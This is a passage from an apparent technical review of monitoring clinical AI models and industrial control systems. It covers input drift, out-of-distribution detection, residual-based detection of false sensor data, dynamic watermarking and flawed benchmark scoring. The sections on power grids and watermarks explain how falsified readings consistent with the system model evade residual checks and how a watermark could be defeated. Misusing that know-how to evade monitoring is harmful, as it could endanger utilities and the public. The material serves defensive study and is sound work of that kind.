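In hospitals, a model can appear to lose accuracy because staff act on its warnings. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who would otherwise have died, and the patient survives, the warning looks like a false alarm.

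Neither approach is reliable for small groups of patients. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable averages can hide drift in vulnerable groups. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that hospitals often don't record the characteristics that define such a group, so they cannot simply monitor its share of the inputs.

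US regulators have not chosen between monitoring inputs and monitoring performance. The research programme described in the FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* covers both changes in inputs and the performance of outputs. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the agency's request for comment emphasises continuous monitoring of performance in use.

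### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Several methods are intended as a compromise: they estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, which don't yet have correct answers attached. Each replaces the missing answers with an assumption about what has stayed the same.

Reweighting old results to match the new mix of inputs gives an estimate of the effect on accuracy. For example, Annalise Enterprise's strictest setting found 84.5% of strokes on thin slices and 78.1% on thick ones. If thin slices fall from 70% to 50% of scans, as in the PSI example, the expected share of strokes found falls from 82.6% to 81.3%. That shift, which has a PSI of 0.18 and by convention calls for an investigation, would mean about one more missed stroke in 80. The estimate assumes that accuracy at each thickness is unchanged. If the thick slices come from a new scanner with noisier images, the real loss could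 be much larger.

A second method uses the model's own probabilities and assumes they still match actual rates. In the earlier fever example, a virus cut the share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis from 30% to 15%. A model that had learned the old share would still estimate a 30% risk for each of 200 feverish patients, so the hospital would expect 60 cases when there were only 30.

A third method assumes that only the frequency of the disease has changed. A bleeding detector with Heuron ICH's accuracy flags about 32 of the example hospital's 200 daily scans. If it begins to flag 40, the method estimates about 21 bleeds instead of the usual ten, which would make 44% of the alerts correct. But the same 40 alerts would result if the number of bleeds were unchanged and a noisy scanner had raised the false alarm rate from 12.4% to 16.5%. Only 22% of the alerts would then be correct. A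 radiologist could tell the two situations apart by reading the 40 flagged scans, but not from the number of alerts alone.

A program can also learn to predict a model's errors from past cases. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their predictor explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. They attribute this to their weak predictor rather than to the approach.

Simpler signals did better in the experiment, but only for some kinds of harm. The shift in the average predicted probability worked well for estimating the loss in the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Its error was less than half that of a baseline that assumed the same average loss for every change. For the loss in AUC, it did worse than the baseline, and a signal from the internal features did best. An operator therefore has to decide which kind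 of error matters before choosing a signal. For bleeding alerts, for example, missing a bleed matters more than giving a probability of 70% when it should have been 60%.

### Evidence that would decide between them

None of these studies ran both kinds of monitoring side by side in hospitals in real time. Kore and colleagues studied one natural change, Subasri and colleagues used past records, and Badea and colleagues created the changes they studied.

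A decisive study would run input and accuracy monitoring in parallel at many hospitals, with both set to the same false alarm rate. Doctors would confirm the correct answers for a random sample of patients every week, including weeks without an alarm. If they checked only after alarms, the study would miss harm that left the inputs unchanged. The researchers would also have to state beforehand how large a loss of accuracy counts as harmful.

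The study could then measure how many harmful changes each method detected, how early it detected them, and how many of its alarms involved no harm. If input alarms usually came weeks before confirmed losses of accuracy, the case for monitoring inputs would be strong even where correct answers arrive fairly soon. If most input alarms involved no harm and most losses of accuracy came without an alarm, hospitals would do better to spend the money on confirming more diagnoses.

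Harmful changes may be rare, which makes it expensive to study how reliably an input monitor detects them. If ten occurred and the monitor detected eight, its true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing that range would take dozens of hospitals or many years.

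## Detecting a single input that does not belong

One knee scan among the example hospital's 200 daily head scans will barely shift any average, but the bleeding detector will produce an output for it. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such an input before anyone uses the output. It compares the input with those on which the model works. Methods differ in what they compare, so they miss different inputs.

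### Header rules and simple measurements

The simplest detector checks the scan's header against the input specification. For a model that expects head scans, this check rejects a scan labelled "knee" but misses a knee scan labelled as a head, along with any other problem the header doesn't record.

A program can also measure the image itself. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested a small classifier that separates retinal photographs from other medical images. Retinal photographs are round, reddish and dark at the corners, and the classifier used 39 measurements of such properties. At the lowest resolution, it classified 99.9% of the external test images correctly and took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for a neural network on the same kind of processor. But the task was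 easy, and the paper lists two of the four external sources among the training sources. Such measurements are useful for excluding the wrong kind of image, but they would not reveal an unfamiliar disease in a normal-looking photograph.

### Distance from ordinary inputs

Range rules treat each measurement separately. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how measurements vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

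Here x is the input's list of measurements, μ is the list of their averages in the reference data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each measurement varies and how closely it varies with the others.

Suppose the water company records a pump's power use and flow. It standardises both, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.9. For readings a and b, the formula becomes:

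d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

For the pair (2, 2), high power and high flow, d² is 0.8/0.19, or 4.2, which gives a distance of about 2.1. For (2, −2), high power and low flow, d² is 15.2/0.19, or 80, which gives a distance of about 8.9. In both pairs, each reading is two standard deviations from its average, so the individual readings are equally ordinary. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 12% of ordinary pairs lie further out than the first pair and practically none lie further out than the second. Under the same assumption, a distance threshold of 3 would falsely flag about 1% of ordinary pairs.

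For images, a program applies the formula to the features that the model calculates internally. It usually measures the distance to the average of the nearest class, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding". One average and one covariance matrix can describe only a single oval cloud of points. If scans from two scanners form two separate clouds, the average may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange scan that falls there will seem ordinary.

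A nearest-neighbour method stores the features of every reference scan, finds the k scans closest to a new one, and uses the distance to the kth as the anomaly score. With k at 1, a single bad scan in the reference data makes similar bad scans look ordinary. A larger k makes rare but valid scans look unusual. If one head scan in 200 shows a metal implant, a reference set of 600 will contain about three, so with k at 5 the fifth-nearest neighbour of a new implant scan will usually be a scan without an implant.

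Both methods rely on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537. The AUC here is the probability that the detector rates a random foreign input as stranger than a random ordinary one, so 0.537 is barely better than guessing.

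A detector can also miss an obvious mark. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested skin-lesion classifiers on photographs with ink marks, which the training images lacked. The AUC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. The team attributes this to colour changes lying mostly along directions in which the features of ordinary images already vary a lot. The formula gives such directions little weight, as it did when the pump's power and flow rose together. The missed marks also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points with black ink and 20 with purple.

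### Rebuilding the input

In another approach, the developer trains a separate network to compress ordinary scans and rebuild them. For a new scan x with N pixels and a rebuilt version x̂, the score is the average squared difference:

e(x) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

A network trained to reconstruct images should perform poorly on structures absent from its training data. But averaging the error over the whole image hides small abnormalities. If an unfamiliar lesion covers 1% of the pixels and has ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 9%. A very capable network can also reconstruct foreign images well, which keeps their error low.

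The evidence for this approach is mixed. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods, and in their skin-image tests only a reconstruction method never did worse on marks unlike the lesions than on marks resembling them. This may be partly because it doesn't depend on the classifier's features. Li and colleagues, however, found that the training error of a modern image-generating network could not separate foreign images from ordinary ones.

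### The model's own confidence

A classifier typically ends with a softmax, a formula that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these is the simplest confidence score:

s(x) = max p(y = c | x), taken over all classes c

The method flags an input when this value is low. It needs no reference data or second network, only access to the model's probabilities, which a vendor may not provide.

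A bleeding detector has to divide 100% confidence between "bleeding" and "no bleeding" even when the image shows a knee, and it may give 99% to one of them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of high confidence on unfamiliar input in a model that identifies surgical instruments. When the model labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic kidney operations on pigs.

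Low confidence can also be appropriate for a familiar input. A model may give a probability of 55% to a faint bleed on which radiologists disagree, even though it was built for that kind of scan. In tests with everyday photographs, Li and colleagues found that the model was less confident about pictures with several correct labels. As a result, confidence scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

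### Far cases and near cases

A knee scan sent to a model for head scans is a far case, while a head scan showing a disease absent from the training data is a near case because the organ and format are familiar. Researchers define near and far cases differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near cases are classes withheld from the same dataset, and far cases are other types of image. Gutbrod and colleagues count CT scans as a near case for a model trained on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain. The CT scans show the same people's brains, but CT and MRI differ so much that the model's results on CT are likely to be unreliable.

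Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on 14 datasets, grouped around three models:

- The first model identifies dividing cells in tissue samples. Its near cases include other types of cancer, and its far cases are cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains.
- The instrument model uses videos of gallbladder surgery. Its near cases are other operations and instruments, and its far cases are bowel polyps and eye surgery.
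- The third model looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. Its near cases are brains with strokes or tumours, along with the CT scans, and its far cases are MRI scans of the heart and abdomen.

The table gives the AUC of five methods, first for near cases and then for far ones. ViM combines the model's features with its class scores.

| Method | Cells, near / far | Surgery, near / far | Brain MRI, near / far |
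|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers of the network | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Highest class probability | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |

The brain model's far cases are the most similar to the misdirected knee image, and every method in the table that uses features separated them perfectly. The surgery results show that far cases are not always easy. Three of the methods that use features did worse on eye surgery and bowel polyps than on other operations. An AUC of 0.38 means that the method usually rated the foreign images as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

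A detector with a good AUC can still miss many foreign images. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested another detector on MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. It was perfect on far cases and had an average AUC of 0.90 on near ones, but it accepted 29% of the near foreign images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. At the same setting, in the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, ViM accepted 49% of the near cases and the method based on the highest class probability accepted 92%. This setting would also cause ten false alarms a day at the example hospital.

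### Why a high test score may not transfer

The many-layer Mahalanobis method leads the table by a wide margin, but the researchers describe its results as potentially misleading. The method learns how much weight to give each layer from examples of foreign images, and the researchers took these examples from the same near datasets on which they later tested it, though not from the same images. A hospital couldn't do this for a disease that nobody has identified yet, because it would have no examples to collect.

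The method also depended heavily on differences in equipment. It separated the images almost perfectly when both the type of cell and the scanner had changed, but did much worse when only the type of cell had changed. Images of a new disease will come from a hospital's own scanner, which is the harder case.

Li and colleagues showed the same dependence in a simple experiment. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In a separate test, they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unrelated pictures. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. In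 a hospital, a model trained this way could handle images from a new scanner less well.

Small tests with easy anomalies are even weaker evidence. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for its detector, or one error, on 50 brain scans and 50 foreign images. The foreign images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures, and the paper lists brain CT and damaged MRI slices as harder tests for future work. Even a detector that missed none of 50 foreign images could have a true miss rate of about 6%.

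An operator can therefore learn more by testing a detector on the wrong inputs it could plausibly receive than by relying on a published score. The example hospital could test a detector on knee scans, head scans with contrast, scans blurred by movement and scans from a machine it is about to install. It should not use these same scans to set the detector's threshold. This test measures how well the detector catches accidental errors, but not whether it would catch an input that an intruder designed to get past it.

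### What theory rules out

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and can calculate a likelihood for any new image. Flagging images with a low likelihood can miss foreign ones, because the model may give them a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a model on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles and testing it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. The average was 3.46 for new photographs of animals and vehicles and 2.39 for house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical new photograph.

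The effect appeared in three types of generative model, but only in one direction. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the images of animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. A model might therefore assign a high likelihood to a blank or badly underexposed scan.

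One reply is that high likelihood is the wrong criterion. For 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the single most likely combination is all zeros, but a random draw is nearly always at a distance of about 55 from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), from the same group, proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the likelihoods of ordinary inputs, so that an unusually high value also raises an alarm. This worked in several of the difficult cases, but it can't work when foreign and ordinary images have similar likelihoods.

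Li and colleagues make a more general objection to likelihood. The probability that an input is foreign depends on how common such inputs are in both foreign and ordinary data, and a model of ordinary data covers only the latter. Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings average 0, its faulty readings average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary readings gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood and has an AUC of 0.86. A simple rule that flags the highest readings has an AUC of 0.92, because it uses the fact that this sensor's faulty readings tend to be too high.

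In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector trained only on ordinary data can come as close as desired to the best possible performance, given enough data. They proved that no method can guarantee this for every combination of ordinary and foreign data. If the two overlap, ordinary examples alone can't determine where to draw the boundary. The guarantee can also fail without overlap. They proved that it is possible under stronger assumptions, including in far cases, where images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style.

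Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, without one limit for all cases. This improves the theory, but a hospital facing an unknown disease would still not know whether it had enough scans. Both results allow for detectors that work well on a stated kind of anomaly, but a vendor's claim to detect anything unusual deserves more suspicion.

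### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss many of a classifier's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by using the known labels of 27 mixed sets of ordinary and foreign images. When the foreign images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones. The detector also rejected images that the classifier had labelled correctly. After one increase in brightness, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

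The share of errors that a detector of unusual inputs misses depends on the mix of foreign and ordinary inputs, and foreign inputs are much rarer in a hospital than in these tests. With Heuron ICH's accuracy, the example hospital's bleeding detector makes about 25 errors a day on ordinary head scans. If one foreign scan a day adds another error, a perfect detector of unusual inputs would prevent only that one of the 26 errors.

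The alternative is to predict errors directly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends ranking outputs by confidence, setting aside the least confident ones, and measuring the error rate among the rest at every threshold. Suppose the hospital sets aside 20 of its 200 daily results and these contain 15 of the 25 errors. The error rate falls from 12.5% across all 200 results to 5.6% among the remaining 180.

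The simple confidence score, which is the highest class probability, does well on this task. Jaeger and colleagues found it to be the best method overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced method that consistently beat it on familiar medical images, and the score's AUC for separating errors from correct answers was above 0.75 on every dataset. Yet the same score comes last in the table of foreign images above. More recent work treats the two tasks separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, treats unusualness as at best a rough proxy for error.

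For models that outline an organ or a tumour, some developers train a second network to estimate how accurate each outline is. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes this approach. The second network must learn from outlines that experts have checked, so its estimates for an unfamiliar organ may be as poor as the outlines themselves.

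Error prediction can't replace a check for unusual inputs. If the bleeding detector reports "no bleeding" for a knee scan labelled as a head, the output is true of the image but useless to the patient. The hospital needs header rules and a feature-based detector to catch the knee scan, and a confidence score to flag head scans the model is unsure about.

Merging the two scores is risky. On surgical videos with moderate smoke, ViM, which merges them, did clearly worse than its feature-based score alone because its confidence score was worse than chance. Separate alarms avoid that problem but produce more false alarms. Two independent checks with a false alarm rate of 5% each would together flag almost 10% of ordinary scans, or about 20 a day, and the hospital would still have to decide what staff should do with them.

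## Detecting manipulated sensor readings in industrial processes

Sensor readings from a plant have to obey physical laws, so a detector can check them against those laws as well as against past readings. For example, the level in a tank must agree with the flows in and out, even on a day unlike any in the reference data. A detector can only compare a head scan with other scans, because no law of nature determines what the scan must look like.

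### The residual of a small tank

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 square metres, and its meters report an inflow of 3 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 2. If those readings are right, the tank gains 1 cubic metre an hour and its level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If the level reading stays flat, it differs from the expected rise by 0.5 metres an hour, a difference engineers call the residual. Unless the tank is leaking, a large residual means that at least one reading is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

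Even working meters never agree exactly, so the company needs a threshold for the hourly residual. If ordinary errors give the residual a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a threshold of 0.26 metres would raise a false alarm in about 1% of hours, or 88 times a year. This threshold can still miss small errors that add up. If the level reading falls a further 0.1 metres below the true level each hour, the residual will usually stay under the threshold, but after ten hours the reading will be a metre too low. The company can catch this by also comparing the change in level with the total flows over ten hours.

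### State estimation in a power grid

Power companies apply the same check to hundreds or thousands of meters at once. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know directly, so it estimates the state of the grid from the meters it has. The state usually consists of the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, which determine how much power flows along each line. A common simplified model is:

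z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H converts any state into the readings it should produce. A program finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to precise meters, and raises an alarm if the remaining disagreement exceeds a threshold τ:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the company can calculate the threshold for any false alarm rate from the size of the errors and the number of spare readings, m − n.

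The tank has three readings but only two unknowns, inflow and outflow, because the flows determine the change in level. The readings can be checked against each other only because there is one more reading than there are unknowns. If the level reading is flat and all three meters have errors of the same numerical size, the best fit is an inflow of 2.83, an outflow of 2.17 and a rise of 0.33. The fit spreads the error over all three quantities, so one bad sensor also distorts the flow estimates that the control room sees.

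### False data that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check can't detect false data that are themselves consistent with the model. Suppose the changes to the readings are exactly those that a different state of the grid would have caused. If the two states differ by c, the readings change by Hc, the estimate changes by c, and the residual stays the same:

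(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

A lower threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

The tank's true inflow is 3 and its true outflow is 2, so the level is rising by half a metre an hour. If the control room instead sees an inflow of 3, an outflow of 3 and a flat level, these readings are consistent with each other and physically possible, but the outflow and level readings are false.

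In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker would usually need to control only ten meters to shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. The attacker would also need to know the grid's current configuration. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that maintenance often changes this configuration and that many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced control-room staff might also notice something odd. The result shows that the check has a weakness, but not that such attacks are easy or common.

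Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model, which is less accurate for large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that residual tests can also fail under the more exact alternating-current (AC) model if the false readings obey its equations. But the equations also restrict an attacker. *Protection Against False Data Injection Attacks Considering Degrees of Freedom* notes that someone who controls a set of meters may be unable to change all of them by arbitrary amounts without detection.

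### Which sensors to protect first

One independent, protected sensor can expose readings that have been falsified to agree with each other. If the tank has a second level sensor that the intruder can't reach, it will show a rise of 0.5 metres an hour while the other readings imply none. To avoid an alarm, the intruder would have to leave the level reading correct. They could still raise both flow readings by the same amount, but that would not hide an overflow.

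Protecting only the inflow meter would be less useful. The true inflow is 3, so the false set of readings (3 in, 3 out and a flat level) would still be consistent. The company should therefore first protect a sensor that directly measures the quantity whose falsification could cause harm.

Ruling out every consistent falsification requires protecting more sensors. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, for the linear grid model, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient. This is a minimal set from which the whole state can be calculated. For the tank, any two of the three readings would be enough. A grid with hundreds of unknowns would need hundreds of protected meters.

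Two cheaper approaches provide only partial protection. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the least expensive set of meters that protects the most important state variables. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) uses one fast step-by-step method to choose which measurements to protect and another to place secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

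These plans assume that a protected meter cannot be compromised. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, call this a very strong assumption and instead let the risk to each meter depend on how much the company spends defending it. That is more realistic, but the company would have to estimate how much risk each purchase removes. Knowing which sensors are secure can also improve detection. In simulations for *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), a detector that used this information increased the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false alarm rate.

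### Learned models of normal behaviour

A whole treatment plant, with chemical dosing, filters and dozens of valves, is harder to describe with equations than a single tank. A model can instead learn the plant's normal patterns from recorded data. It typically predicts each reading from earlier readings and other sensors, and the prediction error serves as the residual. The Mahalanobis distance can combine the errors from many sensors into a single number.

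A learned model reflects a plant's operating routines as well as physical laws. If a pump has always started at 6 a.m. and the company moves pumping to the night to save money, the model may raise an alarm even though the tank's water balance still holds. Learned models can cover more of a plant than hand-written equations, but they need more attention whenever the plant's routine changes.

### Adding a small signal to the controls

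Replayed readings can pass checks based on both physical equations and learned models. An active check tests whether the readings respond to what the plant is doing now. The control system adds a small random signal, called a dynamic watermark, and a detector looks for its effect in the readings.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea with a single measured quantity y:

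y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·(u[t] + e[t]) + w[t]

Here u is the ordinary control command, e is the watermark, w is random disturbance, and a and b describe how the system responds. Unlike genuine readings, replayed readings contain the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one.

Suppose the small tank's pump randomly adds or subtracts 0.2 cubic metres an hour, which should move the level by an extra 0.1 metres up or down. Each hour, the detector subtracts the expected change in level, including this extra movement, from the reported change. It reverses the sign of the difference for hours when the pump subtracted water, and averages the results. Genuine readings give an average near zero, typically within 0.02 metres after 25 hours if the hourly error is 0.1 metres. Replayed readings give about −0.1 metres, because they don't include the extra movement from the pump's current random changes.

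Doubling the signal's strength would reveal the replay in about a quarter of the time but also double the disturbance to the process. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same trade-off between detection and control. The disturbance may hardly matter for a water tank but may be too large for a chemical process with narrow limits.

Recent work has extended watermarking to more complicated systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes how to add a watermark to systems that don't follow linear equations, without redesigning their controllers. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) covers machines that steer by camera. When an attack seems likely, the machine switches to a controller that doesn't use the images.

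The watermark has to stay secret, because an intruder inside the controller, as in the Stuxnet attack, might see it and add the expected response to the false readings. The company can make this harder by generating the watermark in the pump's own drive and running the check there.

### Attacks on test plants

Researchers usually test these detectors on recordings from small plants in which they have staged attacks. Two of the best-known datasets come from plants at the iTrust research centre in Singapore. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down treatment plant, and Water Distribution (WADI) is a small version of a city's supply network. A third dataset, HAI, comes from a setup that combines real industrial equipment with a simulation of power generation.

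The SWaT and WADI figures below come from *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021), and the HAI figures come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

| Dataset | Process under attack | Variables | Recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six stages of water treatment | 51 | 7 normal days, 4 days with attacks | 41 |
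| WADI | Storage, chemical dosing and distribution of water | 123 | 14 normal days, 2 days with attacks | 15 |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment | 86 | 4 normal periods, 2 periods with attacks | 50 |

Most papers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attacked readings that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

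Recently reported detection results differ widely. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.944 on SWaT, 0.902 on WADI and 0.923 on HAI. Its detector found 97.2% of attacks on single points and 91.7% of coordinated attacks on several points. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and only 0.615 on WADI, though it describes its WADI score as the best among the methods it compared. It attributes the lower score partly to three WADI attacks that changed readings by less than the normal noise. Both teams tested their own detectors, and the choice of scoring method can change a result by as much as the two papers differ.

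### How random guessing got a high score

Many studies score detectors using a rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The argument for it is that a single alert may be enough for staff to act.

Point adjustment inflates the scores of random guessing when attacks are long. Suppose an attack lasts 1,000 readings and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. The program will almost certainly flag at least one reading during the attack, and point adjustment then counts all 1,000 as detected. If attacks of this length make up 5% of the data, the program's F1 score rises from about 0.02 to 0.91.

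Kim and colleagues compared random guessing with seven published methods on the real datasets, using the threshold that gave each method its best score.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted / unadjusted | WADI, adjusted / unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.969 / 0.216 | 0.965 / 0.109 |
| GDN, the best published method | 0.935 / 0.81 | 0.855 / 0.57 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.869 / 0.789 | 0.695 / 0.331 |

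With point adjustment, random guessing beat all seven published methods on both datasets, SWaT and WADI. Without the adjustment, guessing scored about the same as flagging every reading. Adjusted scores are therefore not a reliable way to rank detectors. The published methods also did poorly against an untrained network. Only GDN beat it on WADI, and only GDN and one other method beat it on SWaT.

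In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found test data with anomalies that were too easy to detect, too common, wrongly labelled, or concentrated near the end of a recording. A single line of code could solve 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in a popular collection from Yahoo. That figure is specific to Yahoo's data, but anomalies are also too common in the SWaT water-treatment test data, where attacks make up about 12% of the data, far more than any utility would expect.

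Even without point adjustment, scores on SWaT can be misleading because one attack lasts ten hours, roughly two-thirds of all the attacked time. A detector that found only this attack could reach a recall of about 65% while missing the other 40 attacks.

### What better scoring shows

Kim and colleagues proposed counting all the readings in an attack as detected only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of them. They averaged the F1 scores across every percentage. Random guessing scored 0.41 on SWaT, compared with 0.88 for a trained network. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes two other options, which count each attack once or require an alarm within a set delay. A delay limit suits operators well because an alarm is of little use after a tank has overflowed.

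Chance can still inflate the newer scores. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several on 250 series from other fields. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series. The best of 41 random attempts came that close on 98% of the series under one score, but on fewer than 10% under most scores based on precision and recall. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes subtracting the score expected from random guessing. A buyer can check for the effect of chance by asking a vendor for the results of every run and of a random detector on the same data.

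Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five learned detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. They set each alarm threshold to flag 1% of readings in the normal training data. On later normal readings from SWaT, four of the detectors flagged about 80%. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

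Other alarm settings produced more usable results. GDN predicts each sensor's readings from related sensors. NSIBF combines a learned model of the plant with a filter that updates its estimate of the plant's state as new readings arrive.

| Dataset and detector | Alarm setting | Attacked readings flagged | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI, GDN | Fixed threshold on a Mahalanobis score | 72.1% | 2.19% |
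| HAI, GDN | Fixed threshold on a GDN-style score | 38.4% | 0.51% |
| SWaT, NSIBF | Threshold based on recent scores | 71.1% | 3.3% |
| SWaT, GDN | Threshold based on recent scores | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| SWaT, GDN | Regularly updated reference data | 35.1% | 1.3% |

These rates are much less impressive than the F1 scores above 0.9, and a working plant would have far fewer attacks than the test data. Suppose a plant scores its readings every ten seconds, and an intruder falsifies them for one hour in a year. At the first setting in the table, GDN would flag about 260 of the 360 false readings and about 69,000 genuine ones. Many of those flags would come in long runs, and staff could treat each run as one alarm, but nearly all the alarms would still be false.

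### Changing operations and few recorded attacks

The high false alarm rates on SWaT arose within an 11-day experiment. A working plant also has seasons, new pumps and changes in demand, so its learned models may go out of date faster. Shi and colleagues found that updating the reference data improved detection on some datasets and worsened it on others. On WADI, it raised GDN's AUC from 0.450, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.785. On SWaT, frequent updates added part of the ten-hour attack to the reference data for normal operation.

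Updating only after a persistent change gave an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. The researchers applied this rule to complete recordings, so a plant could not have used it the same way during operation. On a set of short chemical processes, updating improved results for only 5 of the 17 recordings that met the rule. On BATADAL, a dataset of attacks on water distribution networks, updates changed GDN's AUC by at most 0.055.

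Physical equations can also go out of date. If a maintenance crew opens a bypass around the tank's outflow meter, the water balance no longer describes the tank. A grid's matrix H changes whenever a line goes out of service, so the control centre needs correct switch positions as well as correct meter readings. These changes also make an attack harder, because an intruder with last week's H may produce false data that don't fit the current one.

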